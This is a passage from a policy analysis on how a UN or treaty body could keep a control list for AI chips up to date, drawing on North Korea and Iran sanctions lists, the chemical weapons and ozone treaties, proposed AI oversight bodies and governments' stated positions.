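The Committee's text began to differ from its source 66 days after the Committee approved it. On 7 December 2017, the Wassenaar members changed the wording of an entry on radar-absorbing materials, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) shows. The UN list still has the old wording. The difference may not matter in that case, but exporters and licensing offices now have two texts to compare. Wassenaar members also change numbers, and in 2016 they modified the parameter in two entries on software and technology for computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's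 *Summary of Changes to 2016 Lists*.

A footnote to the October 2017 list limits its value as a model by providing that the Committee's agreement "shall not be considered as a precedent" for other Council committees, its own future work or multilateral mechanisms. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 April 2016 from the Chair* (2016) has a similar disclaimer about export-control regimes. China does not belong to Wassenaar or the MTCR, so it had reason to avoid endorsing their lists in general. The disclaimers were probably among the concessions needed for agreement. Governments can still propose the same words again, but they could not present the neural network entry as an agreed international definition of an AI chip.

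### The Committee's own thresholds

The March 2016 list is the best example of the Committee setting its own thresholds. It covers maraging steel with a strength of 1,500 MPa or more, compared with 1,950 on the NSG's list, and aluminium alloys of 415 MPa or more, compared with 460. A centrifuge tube made from 1,500 MPa steel could still reach about 433 metres a second, only 12% slower than one made from steel at the NSG's threshold. Drafters of a chip embargo would be making the same choice if they set a low threshold.

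For some goods, the Committee set no performance thresholds. The same list bans laser welding equipment, plasma cutters and machine tools that can move along four or five axes, however precise or powerful they are. This makes classification easy and leaves no thresholds to update, but it is practical only for a country that buys few machine tools.

The 2016 list also contains an outdated cross-reference. For one type of metal-forming machine, it refers to the description in Revision 9 of the NSG's Part 2, which the Committee replaced with Revision 10 in 2017. If the NSG changes such an entry, the two UN lists could describe the same machine differently.

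### How the Iran sanctions referred to the lists

Under the licence system in Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran, states could sell Iran NSG-listed goods if the Council approved each sale in advance. A commission of the parties to the agreement examined each application first, and its recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it within five working days.

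That default was much stronger than the one for North Korea's lists, because silence produced a definite result, but it applied only to individual sales. The resolution named Revision 12 of Part 1 and Revision 9 of Part 2, and later NSG versions applied only once the Council had updated the reference. The United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items* (2017) records the decision of 1 August 2017 to adopt the versions of November 2016.

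Restoring a resolution that cites a fixed version of a list can also bring back an outdated list. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in Resolution 2231 to restore the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran, although Russia and China dispute that the step was valid. One of the restored texts, Resolution 1929 of 9 June 2010, names Revision 7 of Part 2, the dual-use list. The NSG published Revision 8 three weeks later, so the restored resolution, as worded, uses a list that had been out of date for 15 years. States must also block other goods that they judge could help Iran's enrichment or weapons work, which narrows the gap by an amount that depends on each state's judgment.

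### How far the nuclear record applies to chips

The Committee issued no new list between October 2017 and November 2025. A delay like that hardly matters for steel, but it would matter a great deal for chips. The performance of data-centre chips doubles about every 1.4 years, so it would have increased about fiftyfold over that period. By November 2025, a TPP threshold set in 2017 would have covered large numbers of ordinary computers.

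The Committee also had an easier job than a chip committee would. The five permanent members belong to the NSG and had already agreed to each new list there, so adopting it required no further concession on substance. No supplier group has agreed on an entry for AI chips. A UN committee would have to negotiate the figures itself, while the United States and China compete in the chip market, or wait for producers to agree on them elsewhere.

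The Committee's work on conventional arms only partly answers this objection. China accepted long lists in Wassenaar's wording without belonging to Wassenaar, and the Committee finished them in weeks. This shows that members can borrow technical text from a group to which some of them do not belong. But the members had just agreed to punish North Korea for a nuclear test, and North Korea bought little high technology openly, so China lost almost no legitimate trade by accepting a threshold for it. A worldwide rule on chips would affect China's own manufacturers, buyers and military.

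The record suggests that UN bodies can create a technical list quickly after a crisis. It gives little reason to rely on them to revise the list every year, because the Committee failed to do so even when it only had to change a revision number.

Commercial pressure might make a chip committee more active. No large industry loses sales because the NSG keeps its threshold for steel, but chipmakers would complain as soon as laptops or gaming cards came close to a TPP threshold, and their governments would then have a reason to demand a review. However, the pressure would mostly be to raise the threshold. If a state wanted to lower it because better algorithms had made weaker chips more dangerous, it would need the same consensus without an industry's support.

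## Choosing a procedure to keep the list current

Suppose the list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, laptops are about to reach that figure, and most governments want to raise it to 8,000. How long this takes depends mainly on who has to agree. Drafters could choose among five procedures:

| Procedure | Who must agree to the new number | Who can block it alone | Time if nobody objects | Legal certainty |
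|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions committee, by consensus | all 15 members | any member | days or weeks | high: one UN text |
| Committee, then the Council | all 15 members, or nine in the Council with no veto | any permanent member | weeks | high, unless both fail to act |
| An outside body's latest list | the outside body's members | any of them, under consensus | about a year | lower: the text changes outside the UN |
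| A formula in the resolution | nobody, once the formula is in force | nobody | a fixed date | high, if one office publishes the result |
| A technical body | its head, and later its overseers | depends on the overseers | days | lower while a change is provisional |

### Committee and Council decisions

A sanctions committee usually decides in writing. The chair circulates a proposal, which takes effect if no member objects within a few days. A single objection, even from an elected member about to leave the Council, would keep the threshold at 4,800. Such a deadlock can last for years, as it did when the 1718 Committee went eight years without a new list.

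Letting the Council act in the committee's place helps little with AI chips, because the United States and China could each still veto the change.

Drafters could instead have updates take effect by default. Resolution 2231 provided that the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no single state could block the sanctions' return. A chip resolution could similarly bring a technical panel's new threshold into force after 30 days unless the Council rejected it.

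Under this procedure, a single member could no longer block a change, but a single permanent member could force one through. The United States, for example, could veto the rejection of a threshold that the other fourteen members opposed. The procedure could also create doubt about whether a threshold is legally in force, as the dispute over the return of the Iran sanctions shows.

### Automatic references and formulas

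The North Korea resolutions cite particular editions of the supplier lists. A chip resolution could instead cite "the latest version". Changes by the outside body would then bind every state without another UN decision, but Council members outside that body would have to enforce thresholds they had no part in choosing. Some national courts might also hesitate to convict an exporter under a text that a foreign body could change without notice. The UN could reduce the courts' concern by republishing each version with the date it takes effect.

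Even with a formula, a state that objects can dispute the data or withhold its companies' sales figures, so the resolution should name one office to publish the result each year and specify which figure applies if the data are late. Replacing the formula would require a new resolution, which any state with a veto could block.

### Delegating the decision

The Council has let technical staff revise a control list before. In 1991 it approved plans for monitoring Iraq's weapons programmes, under which UN inspectors could update the lists of dual-use goods after informing the Council. The inspectors issued revised lists in 1995. Iraq had just lost a war and the permanent members broadly agreed on disarming it, so the precedent is better evidence of the Council's legal power than of its willingness to use that power for a worldwide rule.

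The EU AI Act is a newer example. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can update the Act's FLOP thresholds without a full new law. Parliament and the member states' Council each have three months to object. A chip treaty could copy that arrangement, but states would have to decide how many objections would overturn a change.

Under a voting rule that requires *k* of *n* votes, a state can block a decision alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. Without vetoes, it would take seven members to block a decision in the Security Council, which requires nine votes out of fifteen. Aarne and Petrie, who compare voting rules for updating the software on AI chips, expect major states to negotiate an effective veto, because otherwise the other states could combine to write a rule that slowed only one country's chips. They also warn that under unanimity, the government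 most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

One design has each set of rules expire after, for example, three months, which gives states more reason to break a deadlock. All the approving states must sign a new set, but a majority can extend the old one. A chip treaty could use the same principle with longer periods. If the parties neither agreed on a new threshold nor extended the old one, a fallback threshold written into the treaty would apply.

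In negotiations, a low fallback threshold puts pressure on governments whose chipmakers want a higher one, and a high threshold does the same to governments that want tighter controls. Letting the list lapse would reward anyone who wanted no controls. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules so that no single state could threaten to shut the system down.

### How the chemical weapons treaty changed its list

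The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, called schedules, in which one state can delay a change but cannot stop it. The treaty's parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after a March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the schedules did not include.

The first delay came before the procedure began. In April 2018 Italy and Russia asked the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), to prepare changes. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the two countries had not fully understood that a member state had to make a formal proposal. No member state made one for another six months.

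| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals |
| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties adopts it |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect |

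Under *CWC Treaty Article 15*, a recommended change counts as approved if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the next conference of all the parties decides. The conference tries for consensus, but if that fails, it can adopt the change after a 24-hour pause by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it.

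Russia had submitted its own proposal, a package of five elements, in November 2018. The Executive Council rejected it by vote, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one element did not meet the criteria. Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia then modified its package, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records. The prospect of a vote probably helped produce the consensus, because Russia could not expect to win by waiting.

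The change took effect 600 days after it was formally proposed. Changes normally take effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies the parties that they have been approved, so without an objection this one could have applied from about October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months. At the growth rate in the MIT study, the performance of data-centre chips would have more than doubled over the 600 days.

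The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes families of molecules by their structure, so each entry covers many compounds, much as a TPP threshold covers many products. Even so, in August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that combined features of several listed ones but was not on the list.

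Kelle emphasises that the treaty also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors can check. For chips, the equivalent of this general ban would be a catch-all clause, although a chip's purpose is harder to establish than a nerve agent's.

### How the ozone treaty changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model than the chemical weapons treaty for numbers that need regular revision. Its original text included a timetable of cuts measured against 1986 levels, and the parties can tighten the timetable through a procedure called an adjustment.

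Under the *Montreal Protocol*, a proposal must reach the parties at least six months before their meeting. They must exhaust every effort at consensus before voting, and the proposal then needs a two-thirds majority to pass. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them, under the provision reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

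The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and the parties made more in 1999. They revised the limits every two or three years without asking every parliament to ratify the new numbers. They reached these decisions by consensus, so the voting rule, like the OPCW's, has mattered mainly because parties could threaten to call a vote.

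Chip negotiators would probably argue most about how to count the votes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority needed to change the controls at first had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The text published by UNEP shows that an amendment replaced the consumption requirement with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries that have special treatment under the treaty and one among the other parties, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

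A chip treaty could require separate majorities of producing and importing states. That would protect importers, but either the United States or China could lose a vote among the producers. A test based on each country's share of AI computing would probably give the United States a veto, since its share is the largest. Requiring separate majorities is therefore the fairest rule for importers but the least likely to attract the United States and China, whose participation matters most.

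Adjustments can change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, but adding a chemical has required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In a chip treaty copied from this model, raising the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 8,000 would be an adjustment, while adding a memory bandwidth limit would require an amendment. Drafters should therefore include every parameter they may need from the start, even if some limits are set too high to affect any chip on sale.

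Both treaties need about a year for a change that nobody opposes. A chip treaty could shorten the notice periods, but exporters and licensing offices would still need time to prepare. It would be better to set each threshold for the date it takes effect rather than the date of the vote. If mass-market chips improve by 36% a year, a threshold of 8,000 today would have to be about 10,900 a year later to exclude the same range of products.

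### Proposed bodies for AI

Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change training thresholds, the size limit for undeclared clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. To remain in force beyond 30 days, a change needs the approval of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

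The procedure makes temporary tightening much easier than loosening. The Director-General alone could halve the cluster limit for a month, for instance, but two governments would have to agree to keep the lower limit after that. Raising the limit would normally need both governments' agreement from the start, because the emergency power applies only where inaction is dangerous.

The draft does not explicitly stop the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on day 31. It also gives owners 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities when the treaty begins, but sets no period for later changes. If owners also had 120 days after an emergency cut, the cut would expire before anyone had to comply.

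*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book by two MIRI researchers, proposes a fifteen-member council. The Security Council's five permanent members would each have a seat but no veto, and the parties would elect the other ten members. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting would decide whether an emergency change stayed in force. If only the required minimum of ten members attended, six votes would be enough.

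A single government would find it much harder to block decisions under the earlier version. The newer version is easier for the United States and China to accept, and Scher and colleagues argue that involving fewer governments in decisions makes the rules more flexible, but that is true only while those governments cooperate. If they stop cooperating, a council of two will stop working sooner than a council of fifteen that can outvote either of them.

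Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Global AI Oversight Council, convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN. The council would set limits on FLOP, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed for controlled chips, classify buyers and update the list regularly. National authorities would continue to issue licences.

The choice of host would largely determine who could object. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a version hosted by either could proceed without China's agreement but would not bind it. A version under the Security Council could bind China, but only if China did not veto it. The proposal's description of the council's powers includes no voting rule, though that is the part that most needs one.

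Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a set of broad capability tests to decide when a threshold should move. If a model reached a given score with less training than earlier models had needed, experts would lower the threshold, adding a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The test results would give a technical body evidence to cite against a government that wanted no change, though governments would then argue about which tests to use.

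### Why no ready-made supplier list exists

Unlike the 1718 Committee, a chip committee would have no suppliers' lists to copy. The nearest equivalent, the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, has a 64-bit computer threshold and a "neural network" entry that doesn't define the term, but nothing like the US control entry 3A090.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list would require consensus among its 42 members, including Russia. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members have imposed broad controls on chip sales to it, and it has little reason to help them improve those controls. The group still adopted revised lists in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the changes were mostly small. Its discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who blocked each proposal, although European officials have complained publicly that Russia's membership holds up new controls.

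Many members have responded by adopting similar controls under their own laws. Other governments have acted separately.

| Government | In force from | Main goods added |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2023 | 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| Netherlands | September 2023 | advanced lithography and other chip-making machines |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | quantum computers and some chip technology |
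| United States | September 2024 | quantum computers, chip-making equipment and technology for advanced transistors |
| Malaysia | July 2025 | permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips |
| European Union | November 2025 | quantum, chip-making and some advanced computing items |

Canada, France, Spain and others have adopted national controls too. The US rule of September 2024 lets exporters send the goods it covers without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which rewards governments for matching the list. Coordinated national controls are a workable substitute for a Wassenaar decision, and no single state can block them.

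These rules do not provide a list that the UN could borrow for AI chips. Most of them cover chipmaking equipment or quantum computers. Malaysia's rule covers AI chips, but it is one country's permit rule and identifies the chips by their American origin. The United States still appears to be the only major supplier with detailed performance thresholds for finished AI chips, and Washington's choice of those thresholds would not be enough for China to accept them.

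Taiwan is another difficulty, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but it belongs to neither the UN nor Wassenaar. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it allows international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A chip list could cover Taiwan's factories in the same way, if Beijing tolerated the arrangement.

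### What governments want

The United States wants controls but not a world body to run them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells officials not to rely only on treaty bodies and to press allies to match American controls. In the Security Council that September, Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he repeated that position a year later. Washington has also changed its own rules often. For example, it abandoned its quotas in May 2025 and eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026. A binding list would limit its freedom to make such changes.

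China supports a central role for the UN but opposes the restrictions that a chip list would probably contain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and named the shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI development. Beijing does not reject export controls in principle. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case licensing of rare earths for making advanced chips, then suspended the measure the following month. Its reluctance in January 2026 to approve H200 imports suggests that it values independence from American suppliers as well as access to their chips.

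Since the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, Russia has questioned whether the Council should deal with the subject at all. In July 2025 it joined the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, in calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for fairer access to the technology. Both positions fit a state already under chip sanctions, and Russia can support a UN discussion of AI while still vetoing a control list.

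Importing states mostly ask for access to computing power. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, all BRICS members, supported the same statement. India also made wider access a theme of its February 2026 AI summit. Some importers have found it more useful to bargain directly with the United States, which in November 2025 authorised companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions.

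Malaysia's permit rule suggests what importers might accept. It lets the country buy and use chips while helping to stop their resale to forbidden customers. A list that guaranteed licences for inspected data centres would suit such importers much better than one that only allowed suppliers to refuse. Agreement is still unlikely soon, because the government with the most detailed controls objects to a global regulator, and those that want the UN to have a role oppose its controls.

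### A UN list, a suppliers' agreement or no list

The best argument for a UN list is that smugglers route chips through countries with weak controls. A Security Council decision would oblige transit states and new chip producers to enforce the list, even if they had never joined a supplier group. It would also give importing governments a legal reason to stop a shipment without appearing to side with the United States. After a serious incident, the Council might agree on a narrow embargo within weeks, as it did with North Korea.

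National governments cannot, however, exempt goods that an outdated UN list still covers, including newer laptops that exceed an old threshold. They can usually go further than the UN requires, so if better algorithms make weaker chips dangerous, they can add those chips to their own lists. A worldwide UN list therefore needs an automatic way to raise the threshold, while governments can handle urgent tightening through their own lists.

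Supporters of a suppliers' agreement can point to how concentrated the supply chain is. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's factories make most of the AI chips. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could change a threshold together in a few months. Neither Russia nor China could block them, and because Huawei's output is small, Chinese factories could for now replace only a fraction of the supply cut off by the controls.

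That works for denying chips to a particular buyer, but it cannot cap China's own computing, and the controls give China a stronger reason to build up its industry. Importers may also resent rules they had no part in making, and the agreement depends on their customs services to prevent resale. The suppliers could address some of these objections by publishing their thresholds and letting importers appeal refusals. They would still need American restraint, because the United States, as the largest supplier, could exempt its own companies whenever it wanted a trade deal.

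The case against any hardware list rests on how quickly algorithms and distributed training are changing. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If this progress continues, a list will burden ordinary buyers long after it stops protecting anyone. Governments would then do better to regulate dangerous uses and the companies that build the largest models.

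This argument is strong against a permanent list meant to deny everyone a fixed capability. It is weaker against a list that delays a particular buyer for a few years or tracks the largest clusters, since those clusters still need thousands of chips. Rules on use also require a way to find violators. The chemical weapons treaty defines its ban by purpose but still lists chemicals, because its inspectors have to know which factories to visit.
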